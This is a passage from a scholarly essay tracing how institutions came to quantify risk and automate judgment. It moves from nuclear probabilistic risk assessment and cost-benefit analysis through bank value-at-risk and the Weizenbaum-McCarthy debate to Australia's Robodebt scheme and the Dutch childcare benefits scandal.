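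In a statement its chairman sent to Congress in January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said that it did not regard the overall estimate of risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, presented this as an admission that some of the government's reassurance had been unfounded. But the commission supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, the general name for this kind of analysis, and according to a record of its correspondence it "has not withdrawn support" for the study as a whole (NRC, 2024). Staff could use the estimates to compare designs, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

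The nuclear industry's supporters thought Lewis had been too harsh. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defends earlier work done for the electricity industry's research institute, argues that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12. It agrees with Lewis that the error bars were too small, and puts the factor at 13.

Ten weeks after the commission's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators, misreading their instruments, reduced the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was paying them too little attention. The accident revived interest in the method. It showed that ranking the likely causes of an accident was useful, though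 it did not show that the figure of one in 20,000 was right.

Even an institution that needs to prevent harm can stop measuring risk when it dislikes the result, especially if a bad figure could threaten a programme. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency once calculated that a mission had an unacceptably low chance of success. The result discouraged it from making more such calculations until the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986.

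### A definition of risk and the order of 1981

In *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick defined risk as the answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each possible accident gives a set of three answers, and the risk is the whole collection:

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩},

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its likelihood and xᵢ its damage. They objected to the common practice of multiplying likelihood by damage. Suppose one plant has a yearly chance of 1 in 100 of killing one person, and another has a chance of 1 in a million of killing 10,000. Both kill 0.01 people a year on average, but a town might reasonably prefer the first.

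Kaplan and Garrick also wanted analysts to say how unsure they were about each likelihood. To meet the objection that no list of accidents is complete, they added a last category for everything the analysts had not thought of. This records the gap honestly, but someone has to judge how probable that category is.

By then, American politicians were asking how to weigh risks against benefits in every field. A two-day hearing on the question in the U.S. Congress around 1980 drew well over 150 people, though the organisers had planned for about 100. In February 1981 President Ronald Reagan issued Executive Order 12291, which told executive agencies, as far as the law allowed, to regulate only if the benefits to society outweighed the costs. For major rules, such as those costing the economy at least $100 million a year, agencies had to send an analysis to the White House budget office. The Army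 Corps of Engineers had long applied this test to dams, and the order extended it to most federal regulation. The order did not bind independent agencies such as the NRC.

The test requires a price for preventing a death. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and saves 20 lives. If officials value each life at $3 million, the benefit is $60 million and the rule fails. At $6 million, the benefit is $120 million and it passes. Habermas would call the choice between these values a practical question, but in the analysis it appears as one technical input among many.

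### Critics of measured risk

Nuclear engineers often thought that the public feared reactors because it misunderstood the figures. The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised a decade of research on how people perceive risk in *Perception of Risk* (1987). In one study, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. By contrast, the experts ranked X-rays seventh and the League members ranked them twenty-second.

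Lay people expected nuclear power to kill few people in an average year, so ignorance of death rates did not explain the gap. They thought that one bad year could be catastrophic, and their ratings also depended on whether a hazard was new, whether they could control it, and whether the people who benefited were the ones in danger. The experts' ratings followed the expected number of deaths more closely. Slovic concluded that each group had something to learn from the other. His surveys undermine the assumption that anyone who rejects the experts' ranking must have the facts wrong. They do not show how much weight a regulator should give to dread, since people may dread something because of a false rumour.

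The German sociologist Ulrich Beck was more concerned with who is held responsible for a hazard. In *Risk Society* (1986) and later books, he argued that industrial societies produce dangers which their laws and institutions cannot trace to anyone, and he called this "organised irresponsibility". One of his cases was a glass factory in Bavaria whose dust, containing lead and arsenic, fell on a nearby town. The source of the dust was not in doubt, yet the court offered to end the case for a fine of 10,000 marks. Other glassworks nearby gave off the same pollutants, which made it hard to prove that this factory had caused a particular injury, and under such rules of proof each polluter becomes less likely to be held liable as the number of polluters grows.

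The Reactor Safety Study is connected to this argument because, according to Hendrie's statement, the AEC began it partly to advise Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits how much nuclear companies have to pay after an accident. Low estimates of risk could therefore help justify limiting the companies' responsibility. But Beck overstates how hard irresponsibility is to avoid. Under the American Superfund law of 1980, courts could make one polluter pay to clean up a whole site that several had contaminated.

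Brian Wynne, a British sociologist of science, studied a case in which experts' figures were wrong because the experts did not know local conditions. In 1986 rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl reactor accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The government restricted the sale of sheep there and said the ban would last three weeks. Scientists expected the caesium to become locked in the soil, as it does in clay. But it stayed available to plants in the acid, peaty soil of the hills, so the sheep kept eating it. Some farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

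Wynne reports in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992) that farmers could have corrected other mistakes. To test a mineral treatment, scientists penned sheep on small plots. The farmers warned that hill sheep would lose condition in pens, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment. Some farmers also suspected that part of the contamination came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where there was a serious fire in 1957. Wynne argues that this suspicion was reasonable given how secretive officials had been about the fire. The farmers could not have measured caesium themselves, so the case supports combining their knowledge with the scientists'.

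Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz turned this idea into a general proposal in *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993), which sorts problems by how uncertain the facts are and how much depends on the decision. When both are low, ordinary applied science is enough. When either is moderate, a professional such as a surgeon or an engineer has to add judgment. When either is very high, they want the evidence checked by an "extended peer community" that includes people like the Cumbrian farmers. They don't say who would choose its members. A company that wants to delay regulation could also exaggerate the uncertainty so that experts no longer decide the matter alone, and a long consultation is hard to hold when a decision is urgent.

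### Cost-benefit analysis as a check on panic

Defenders of measurement reply that public feeling can put lives at risk too. *Risk Within Reason* argues that society overreacts to unlikely but striking dangers, such as traces of carcinogens, and does too little about ordinary ones, such as cars and diet. Spending on the striking dangers leaves less money for reducing the ordinary ones.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed this argument in *Risk and Reason* (2002). People judge a danger by how easily they can remember an example, and they pay little attention to how likely the danger is when they are frightened. News reports and politicians then repeat the alarm until doubting it seems heartless. A requirement to estimate costs and benefits slows this process and makes officials ask what a rule would achieve.

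Sunstein also presents the analysis as a check on interest groups. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1977 led regulators to require scrubbers, machines that remove sulphur from smoke, on new coal-fired power stations, even those that burned low-sulphur coal. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states had lobbied for this because it protected their sales. An analysis that compared scrubbers with burning cleaner coal would have made it easier to see that the rule favoured these producers.

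Sunstein does not think cost-benefit analysis settles every case. When he examined a disputed limit on arsenic in drinking water, he found that reasonable assumptions could put the benefits well below the costs or well above them. He considered the exercise useful because it showed which assumptions mattered. He thinks the analysis should inform officials' judgment, and he would let them depart from the result if they explain why.

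Sunstein's strongest critics do not deny that people panic. Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argue in *Priceless* (2004) that companies supply many of the cost estimates and have reason to inflate them, while benefits such as healthy wetlands often get no number. Interest groups can also shape the figures, as the Corps's rivals and supporters both did. And the 1981 order let the White House delay a rule but gave it no equal power to start one with large benefits. Sunstein's argument is most persuasive where both sides can challenge the inputs.

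### Blame and the documented procedure

A procedure can protect an official from blame whether or not it makes the public safer. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Power describes how inspectors in Britain came to examine an organisation's systems of control more than its work. An inspector who once watched a nurse treat patients might now check whether the hospital had a policy, a form and a signature. In his 2004 essay, Power adds that experts who guard against blame in this way become less willing to give a plain opinion.

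This could lead an official to choose the worse method. Suppose using her own judgment leads to harm in 2% of cases, and following a documented procedure leads to harm in 3%. After a harm, her superiors blame her 90% of the time if she used her judgment, but only 10% of the time if she followed the procedure.

| | Chance of harm | Chance of blame after harm | Chance of harm and blame |
|---|---|---|---|
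| Own judgment | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Documented procedure | 3% | 10% | 0.3% |

The procedure causes 50% more harms but makes her one-sixth as likely to be blamed. She may choose it because she has a family to support, without being lazy or cynical. Software could strengthen this incentive by automatically recording that she followed the procedure. To remove the incentive, her superiors would have to assess her reasons, not just her compliance. Power similarly wants institutions to protect experts who make honest judgments that turn out badly.

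The motive is older than the audits Power describes. John Maynard Keynes remarked in 1931 that a sound banker, if ruined, is ruined in a conventional way along with his fellows. Fear of blame also pushes officials towards the procedure whether or not it is more accurate. If the procedure caused harm in 1% of cases, that fear would push the official towards the better choice, as it might have done for judges who decide bail. It does most damage when the procedure is worse than the person using it, or was never designed for the case at hand.

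### Value-at-risk

In the 1990s, banks adopted their own documented risk measure, value-at-risk. It is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely over a given period. Suppose a portfolio is worth 100 million, and its daily gains and losses are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 million. In a normal distribution, 1% of outcomes lie more than about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the portfolio's one-day 99% value-at-risk is about 2.33 million. The bank should lose more than this on one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year.

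Value-at-risk does not measure how far losses can exceed it. Suppose a trader gains 20,000 on 995 days out of 1,000 and loses 50 million on each of the other five. His 99% value-at-risk is zero because he loses money on only 0.5% of days, even though his average loss is about 230,000 a day. A bank that limits its traders by value-at-risk alone gives them a reason to look for such bets.

In 1996 the Basel Committee, in which central banks and bank supervisors agree on international standards, allowed banks to use their own value-at-risk models to set the capital they held against trading losses. Banks had to calculate value-at-risk at 99% confidence over ten days, using at least a year of past data, and multiply the result by at least three. If losses on different days are independent, the ten-day figure for the portfolio above is 2.33 million × √10, or about 7.4 million, and a multiplier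 of three gives capital of about 22 million. Supervisors raised the multiplier if actual losses exceeded the daily figure too often. Banks also had to test how they would fare in a crisis, but the capital formula did not use the results.

This went further than the NRC had been willing to go with reactors. Software produced a number every day, and a fixed rule turned it into a requirement. Bankers and supervisors still made important choices, since each bank designed its own model and a supervisor had to approve it. Several economists, including Jon Danielsson, warned in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001) that banks with similar models would try to sell the same assets at once, causing the losses the models were meant to measure. British actuaries had earlier raised the same worry about uniform errors.

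In August 2007 the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said that its funds had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns were normally distributed, a loss of even five standard deviations would happen about once in 14,000 years of trading, so the assumption was plainly wrong. Britain's financial regulator concluded in *The Turner Review* (2009) that short runs of past data had made risk look low in the spring of 2007, when the danger to the whole system was very high.

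The Swiss bank UBS lost about $18.7 billion on American mortgages in 2007. Its *Shareholder Report on UBS's Write-Downs* (2008) explains that the bank held large amounts of top-rated mortgage securities and had bought protection against the first few per cent of losses on many of them. UBS's risk reports treated these holdings as fully hedged, so the holdings added almost nothing to value-at-risk. The models used data from five mostly good years. Managers who relied on the risk reports were following an approved procedure, as Power's argument would predict, but the shareholder report also describes people who did not question the business because it was making money.

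Goldman Sachs did better with the same kind of measure. *Risk Mismanagement* (2009), by Joe Nocera, describes how its executives noticed in December 2006 that the mortgage desk had lost money for ten days in a row. The losses were too small to force a decision, but they prompted the executives to meet, review the positions and choose to reduce them. Still, one bank's success is weak evidence that judgment would have saved the others. Many experienced lenders, investors and credit-rating analysts had judged that American house prices would not fall nationwide at once, and the people who built the models shared that belief.

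## Weizenbaum's case against computers that judge, 1976, and the replies

Letting software make decisions about people may wrong them, a concern that does not arise when it calculates a portfolio's value at risk. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum accepted that computers might sometimes reach correct decisions in law and psychiatry, but argued that people should not give them those tasks.

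### ELIZA and automated therapy

Weizenbaum was born in Berlin in 1923 and fled Nazi Germany with his parents at 13. He worked on a system to process cheques for the Bank of America in the 1950s and moved in 1963 to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) explains that ELIZA scanned a sentence for keywords and used a rule attached to one of them to turn the sentence into a reply. The keyword "everybody" ranked above "I" because people who say "everybody" often have one person in mind, so the program could answer "Who in particular are you thinking of?"

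ELIZA's best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum chose this setting because such a therapist can plausibly seem to know almost nothing about the world. He never hid the trick, and in a 1962 article about an earlier program he had written that the author of an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool people, and that his success depends on how many he fools and for how long.

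Knowing that DOCTOR was a program protected people less than Weizenbaum expected. Users quickly became emotionally involved with it, and he concluded that a short exposure could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Fuchs-Kittowski (2023), in *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason*, reports that psychologists wanted to use ELIZA for therapy. Weizenbaum called this cheating, because a therapist has to understand the client's situation. In his 1976 book, he asked how a psychiatrist could view his patients if he thought of himself as an information processor following rules.

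### A pressure older than the computer

Weizenbaum did not think computers had created this way of thinking. Berry quotes his claim that they had "merely reinforced and amplified those antecedent pressures" towards a rationalistic view of society and a mechanistic view of people. According to Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), his evidence included the statistician Karl Pearson, who wrote in 1892, before electronic computers existed, that a scientist should strive to eliminate himself from his judgments. Weizenbaum also borrowed Arendt's description of policymakers who prided themselves on being rational and "did not judge; they calculated". Fuchs-Kittowski recalls him telling friends that he was a critic of society, not of AI.

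This is an early form of the causal claim, although it starts from an ideal of rationality instead of the pursuit of safety. The history of the Army Corps of Engineers supports Weizenbaum on timing, since the Corps tightened its rules before it could have handed them to a computer. To show that computers then amplified the pressure, researchers would need to compare similar offices with and without them, and his examples include no such comparison.

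Weizenbaum's own career suggests a simpler reason why institutions buy computers. Americans wrote about four billion cheques in 1943 and eight billion in 1952, and bankers expected 14 billion by 1960. The banks needed machines because clerks could not keep up. But clearing a cheque takes little judgment, so this example does not explain why an institution would hand over decisions that require a lot of judgment.

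### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum thought that a computer can decide but cannot choose. He used "decide" for something close to calculation, and described a computer's decision as "a logical process which could have only one outcome". Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains that he thought choice comes from judgment, which can include emotions and can compare unlike things without first turning them into numbers. A benefits officer chooses in this sense if she weighs a claimant's missed deadline against his wife's illness without giving points to either.

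The difference between deciding and choosing cannot be that a decision has only one possible outcome. An honest official who refuses every bribe still chooses to refuse. A language model that picks its words partly at random may give two different answers to the same question, but the randomness does not make either answer a choice. Weizenbaum compared computers that make legal or psychiatric decisions to sophisticated coin-flipping.

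A better version of the argument is that only people can compare unlike things without a common scale. This is partly a claim about what machines can do. If a machine weighed deadlines and illnesses as well as the best officers do, Weizenbaum could still deny that it was choosing, but he would need another reason to prefer the officers.

### Shared human history

Weizenbaum also argued that people's judgment depends on how they grow up. *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976) repeats a statement from his book that he saw no limit to how intelligent a computer could become. But he thought its intelligence would always be "alien" in some human affairs, because a computer learns about the world differently from a child raised among people. A judge deciding where a child should live, for example, can draw on memories of having been a child.

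John McCarthy, who directed Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, disagreed in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976). He pointed to people who cannot see, hear or speak, yet come to understand the world much as others do. His example shows that a person can reach this understanding with far less sensory information. It is weaker evidence about computers, because a deaf and blind child still gets hungry, feels pain and grows up with people who look after her.

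People's histories also differ. A judge who has never been poor may have to decide whether a tenant could have paid his rent. Weizenbaum therefore needs to show that a computer, because of its history, makes worse decisions than a judge whose background is very different from the tenant's, and only a comparison can show that. His conclusion is less obvious now than it was in 1976, because developers train language models on a vast amount of what people have written about debt, fear and family life.

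### Tasks that computers ought not to have

More capable machines could overcome both of these objections, but Weizenbaum meant his moral claim to hold regardless. He wrote that the limits on using computers are "ultimately statable only in terms of oughts", and that even a correct decision by a computer in law or psychiatry would rest "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

In the same passage, which *Judging Computation* quotes at length, Weizenbaum also makes the more cautious claim that, since nobody now knows how to make computers wise, people should not now give them tasks that demand wisdom. This claim would no longer apply if somebody built a wise computer, but his bolder claim still would, because he says that computers judge on unacceptable bases "always and necessarily". Reasons for the cautious claim, such as ELIZA's poor understanding, therefore do not support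 the bolder one.

Weizenbaum's writings suggest three possible reasons why the basis of a decision could be unacceptable even when the decision is correct: respect for the person judged, responsibility for the decision, and the effect on the institution.

The argument from respect starts from his statement that an individual is dehumanised whenever he is treated as less than a whole person. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, sets out the reasoning as follows:

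1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of experience that no language can describe.
3. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

In this form the argument still depends on what computers can do, since it would not apply to a machine that did understand human problems. Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, also doubts that treating people as less than whole is always wrong, because a fair election treats voters as anonymous. Weizenbaum accepts that some distance is necessary, since a surgeon could not cut into a patient without it. But he thinks the surgeon should remember that the patient is a whole person, and that nobody should lead the patient to see himself as a mere object.

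Weizenbaum feared that computer therapy would give patients this image of themselves. Researchers could test that by comparing patients treated by programs with patients treated by people. If they found no difference, he could still say that the treatment demeans patients whether or not they notice. This version of the argument doesn't depend on a prediction or on how good the machines are. But it also seems to apply to a clerk who stops a payment by following a checklist, so it isn't an objection to computers in particular.

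Weizenbaum also had a more practical objection, about responsibility. He wrote in 1972 that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", which leaves people with no basis for challenging it. This resembles Arendt's complaint about rule by nobody, but an institution can decide who must answer for a program. Buchanan finds a standard for this in Weizenbaum's book, under which a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. He adds that a program is less dangerous if it can show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. An office that met these conditions would have someone to answer for each decision, so this objection supports better programs and managers more than a permanent ban.

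The conditions may be hard to meet. According to Berry, Weizenbaum thought even huge programs could be understood if they modeled robust theories. Many machine-learning systems, including the British hygiene tool, rely on patterns in past data instead. A language model can explain its answer fluently, but a manager would still need to know whether the explanation describes how the model reached that answer.

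Weizenbaum worried that institutions could no longer do without systems that were meant to help people analyse and decide, but that their users no longer understood. He noted that The New York Times was building a data bank of current events, and asked how long it would be before such a system determined what counted as a fact. Even an accurate program can leave an office with nobody who knows how to handle its cases when conditions change. This risk depends on how the office trains its staff, and the office could reduce it by having them decide some cases without the program.

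### McCarthy's review

Only the argument from respect could permanently rule out a capable, well-supervised program, and Weizenbaum sometimes denied that he had to defend it. When biologists proposed pausing some DNA experiments, he asked why they felt they had to give a reason at all. He thought the obligation not to treat life as an object was reason enough and did not even need to be stated.

McCarthy attacked this attitude in a review that he circulated in 1976 and published in Physics Today the following January. He mainly objected that the book moralises without saying which uses of computers harm whom. By calling some research, such as connecting animal brains to computers, "obscene", Weizenbaum avoided having to show that it was dangerous or would fail. McCarthy argued that once such uses become practical, people should discuss their costs and benefits.

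In his reply to Weizenbaum, McCarthy asked for a definition of obscenity and wondered how a graduate student could be sure of avoiding it. He feared that calling research obscene would encourage people to look for ways to stop it. He also thought Weizenbaum blamed rationality for mistakes that had other causes. If the Defense Department puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, he wrote, critics should attack the assumptions.

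Much of this criticism is fair. If a program decided disability claims more accurately than the staff did, and a minister had to choose whether to keep it, calling it obscene would not help her find out which claimants it hurts, or whether they would be better off with the staff's mistakes. Buchanan, who was more sympathetic to the book, warns that anyone who held an extreme version of its view would prefer the worst human decision-makers to the best possible programs. He also criticises Weizenbaum's advice to follow one's "inner voice". Other people cannot hear that voice, so they have little reason to feel safer because somebody has consulted it. In 1853, British actuaries had asked Parliament for a similar kind of trust.

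Weizenbaum did describe a harm in the case of therapy, comparing computer therapy with prefrontal lobotomy, brain surgery that "cured" certain mental disorders but did terrible harm to the patient. McCarthy replied that an operation that destroys essential parts of someone's personality is not a cure. Both men would therefore reject a treatment that left patients diminished, but they disagreed about whether a computer therapist would have to do this. McCarthy admitted that no existing program was good enough for him to support, and he thought work on one was premature until researchers understood the mind better.

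McCarthy's preference for waiting until a use is practical has a weakness. By the time people can measure the costs and benefits of a system, an office may already depend on it, as Weizenbaum warned. Bringing back the staff the system replaced may then be too expensive.

Some readers objected to the choice of McCarthy as reviewer. The physicist Daniel Greenberger complained in *Book-review complaint* (1977) that the magazine had let "the wolf tend the sheep", because the book criticises McCarthy's own work. His objection to the editors' choice is reasonable, but it does not supply the missing account of who is harmed. McCarthy's criticism that the book contradicts itself has also lasted. Sarasin (2022), rereading the book more than forty years after it came out in German, finds it sweeping, contradictory and even backward-looking.

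### Smith on reckoning and judgment

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith gives a more precise account of what computers lack in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what they do "reckoning", which means manipulating representations without any commitment to whether the world is as they represent it. A program can add up a household's income correctly even if the household does not exist. By judgment he means dispassionate deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action, which is more demanding than weighing the particulars of a case. His argument runs roughly as follows:

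1. A system that judges must direct its thought at the world and distinguish things from its representations of them.
2. It must also distinguish what is actual from what is possible or impossible.
3. It must care about these distinctions and have a sense that something is at stake.
4. Systems built on logic do not meet these conditions, and neither do systems that learn statistical patterns from data.

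Smith concludes that existing kinds of AI can reckon but not judge. He thinks people should use them only if they are prepared to take responsibility for all the data and every step of inference.

Smith's claim that AI systems fail these conditions is partly empirical, and it predates OpenAI's release of ChatGPT by three years. The table shows how researchers could test a language model with a benefits claim.

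| Condition | Test | What success would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing things from representations | The database lists the claimant as living alone, but her letter mentions a lodger. Does the model question the database? | Whether it would notice errors that no document reveals |
| Distinguishing the actual from the possible | Can the model work out what she would receive if the lodger left, without treating him as gone? | Whether it would do so reliably in unfamiliar cases |
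| Caring about the difference | Does the model check more carefully when an error could cost her home? | Whether anything matters to the model |

In Posner and Saran's 2026 experiment, GPT-5 followed the law more consistently than federal judges. This is evidence against the idea that a system needs to care about a case to apply the law to it correctly. But the model worked from a prepared file, and a proper test of Smith's first condition would require cases in which the documents are wrong and the model can seek other evidence.

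*Judging Computation* argues that ChatGPT does not exercise human judgment because its output is a decision computed by many logical functions. But a description of a judge's brain cells would not mention judgment either, so describing the mechanism does not settle whether ChatGPT exercises judgment. A score also cannot show whether a case matters to a model.

Smith's advice about using AI also needs a premise about why caring matters. The premise could be that systems that do not care make worse decisions, but this is an empirical claim, and the record of simple formulas against experts is evidence against it in many kinds of prediction. It could instead be the moral claim that people deserve to have someone who cares decide their case, which is close to Weizenbaum's appeal to respect. Even then, putting a person in charge is not enough, since Smith admits that people often fall short of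 his standard.

Smith also does not explain how to tell which tasks need judgment. Thomas Hobbes, who called reason "nothing but reckoning", would have rejected the distinction between judgment and reckoning. Utilitarians might reject it too, because they think the right act is the one with the best consequences and could let a machine work out which act that is.

Smith also fears that people will be so impressed by reckoning that they will expect less judgment from one another. The history of arithmetic offers some evidence against this. In the eighteenth century people admired feats of mental arithmetic as signs of genius, but once machines could calculate, it became common to dismiss the skill as mindless. People may respond to language models similarly and place more value on whatever the models cannot do.

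### Coeckelbergh on judgment as a political capacity

In *The Political Philosophy of AI* (2022), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh draws on a tradition from Aristotle to Arendt in which people develop judgment by dealing with one another as citizens and imagining one another's positions. A language model can write a persuasive case for a landlord and then for his tenant, but it is not a citizen who has to live with the decision. His account therefore poses a problem that better training or greater capability alone cannot solve.

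Coeckelbergh's account also suggests which tasks need judgment. As in Habermas's pragmatistic model, citizens would debate the threshold for an inspection, though a machine could supply the estimate of risk. The account is less helpful for individual cases. A benefits officer reviewing a file alone is not deliberating with other citizens, and Coeckelbergh acknowledges that political judgment is rare even among people.

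He also claims that officials feel they have no option but to accept an AI system's recommendation, because they cannot follow how the system reached it and its statistical authority seems beyond dispute. Boston's food inspectors, who often ignored the computer rankings, are a counterexample. Coeckelbergh does not regard the loss of judgment as inevitable, because he traces the effects of AI to people's decisions about its design and use, and he thinks those people must answer for them.

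## Automated decisions about welfare, 2015 to 2026

In many welfare offices, the designers whom Coeckelbergh would hold responsible now have more influence over a claim than caseworkers do. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, Dutch scholars of public administration, described this shift in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), using the Dutch agencies for student grants and traffic fines as examples.

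Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis distinguish three kinds of office. In a street-level bureaucracy, a caseworker considers each file and decides it within broad rules. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the caseworker answers fixed questions on a computer, which works out much of the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, software takes data from other databases, decides the case and sends the letter, while the remaining staff build the software, answer questions from the public or handle appeals.

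Discretion moves from the caseworker to the people who turn the law into code. Suppose a law gives a smaller grant to students who live with their parents. A caseworker could ask a student who sleeps at her parents' home three nights a week about her circumstances. A programmer needs one test for everybody, such as the address in the population register, and that choice decides thousands of cases in advance. Bovens and Zouridis thought software had led these agencies to apply the law with almost perfect consistency. But they worried that legislatures had little control over the programmers' choices, and that people with unusual circumstances would suffer.

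Agencies have also failed to document or update the rules in their automated systems. iTnews' *Services Australia to document 40 years of business rules* describes an audit of the system that calculates Australian age pensions. Services Australia had no document listing the system's rules, and it trained staff to trust the calculations. An update in June 2010 introduced an error that lasted a decade and caused A$19.8 million in overpayments. In *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, examined a case in which the department had not updated its system after Parliament changed the law on cancelling jobseekers' payments.

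### Robodebt

Under Australian law, income support falls as a person's fortnightly earnings rise. Claimants report their earnings to Centrelink, the government's benefits agency, while employers report them to the tax office, often as one figure for the year. In 2015 the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, began testing a scheme Australians called Robodebt, which used software to compare the two. If the figures disagreed, the department asked the claimant to explain. If the claimant did not reply or could not find old payslips, the software spread the tax office's yearly figure evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

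Suppose a woman earns 1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefits with no earnings. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above 150 a fortnight. She correctly reports no earnings and receives the full payment. Her yearly earnings are 13 × 1,500 = 19,500, so averaging assigns 19,500/26 = 750 to every fortnight. The software concludes that she should have received

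0.5 × (750 − 150) = 300

less each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights this creates a false debt of 3,900.

The size and direction of the error depend on when people work. The table compares three people who each earn 19,500 in a year and receive benefits for 13 fortnights, assuming the full benefit is at least 675 a fortnight.

| When the person earned the money | Correct reduction per fortnight | Reduction after averaging | Error over 13 fortnights |
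|---|---|---|---|
| Only while off benefits | 0 | 300 | 3,900 too much |
| Evenly all year | 300 | 300 | None |
| Only while on benefits | 675 | 300 | 4,875 too little |

Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and people who move on and off benefits often have unsteady ones. It can also miss part of what someone owes if they reported no earnings, so it is a poor way to recover real overpayments.

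The government presented the scheme as a way to recover overpayments and expected it to save more than A$1 billion. Before the scheme, officials had sometimes averaged incomes, but they had also contacted employers and checked doubtful cases. Reporter.am's *Centrelink was warned robodebts could be inaccurate more than four years ago*, a copy of a 2020 Guardian report, describes internal documents in which computing staff warned that debts might be wrong without a manual step. The department went ahead, and reviews rose from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week. People had to produce payslips going back about six years, although the department had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

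Complaints filled social media and the newspapers by the end of 2016. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefits appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it kept using the method. It conceded the point only in November 2019, when Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The next year it promised to refund more than 460,000 debts. A federal judge later found that it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

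A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "crude and cruel" and found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that relying on averaging alone would probably be unlawful. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* says that an official, Tenille Collins, objected in the same year that nobody had tested the proposal with policy or legal staff. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after Centrelink pursued them for debts. The Australian Government's response quotes the commission's finding that the previous government, led by the rival party, chose to "double down" when people complained.

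People designed Robodebt's faulty rule, and a clerk applying it by hand would have calculated the same false debts. Robodebt is therefore weak evidence against automated systems that apply a sound rule or predict well. But a clerk could have phoned an employer when a debt looked strange, and no department could have hired enough clerks to process 20,000 false debts a week.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

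The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and checks their claims later. In 2013 journalists reported that gangs had registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses to collect benefits, and Parliament demanded stricter control. The same year, the authority introduced a model that gave each application a risk score. Amnesty International explains in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials checked the applications with the highest scores, and that foreign nationality could raise a score.

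The authority formally used the score only to choose files for officials to examine. But according to Amnesty, officials received no explanation of why a file had scored highly. They could not tell whether the score reflected an impossible number of childcare hours or merely a foreign passport, so they had little basis for dismissing the suspicion. Officials often stopped a family's payments during a check.

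When few people cheat, even an accurate test flags mostly honest people. If 1% of 10,000 claimants cheat, a test that catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claimants will flag 90 cheats and 495 honest people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest claimants | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 flagged claimants, 90 have cheated, or about 15%. If the authority considers a missed cheat four times as bad as a needless intervention, it should intervene only when the chance of cheating is above 20%, so the flag alone would not justify intervening. Politely asking for a missing receipt does much less harm than stopping a payment, so the flag could still justify asking.

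The overall error rate can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose 1,980 of the 9,900 honest claimants are foreign nationals, and the test wrongly flags 13% of them but only 3% of the honest Dutch claimants. It then wrongly flags about 257 foreign nationals and 238 Dutch citizens, which again makes 495, or 5% of all honest claimants. Foreign nationals are a fifth of the honest claimants but more than half of those wrongly flagged.

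The scandal involved both the risk model and the tax authority's interpretation of the law, under which parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare bill lost the whole benefit. For example, if a year of childcare cost €12,000, of which the state paid €10,000 and the parents €2,000, parents who could prove only €1,800 of their payments had to return all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019.

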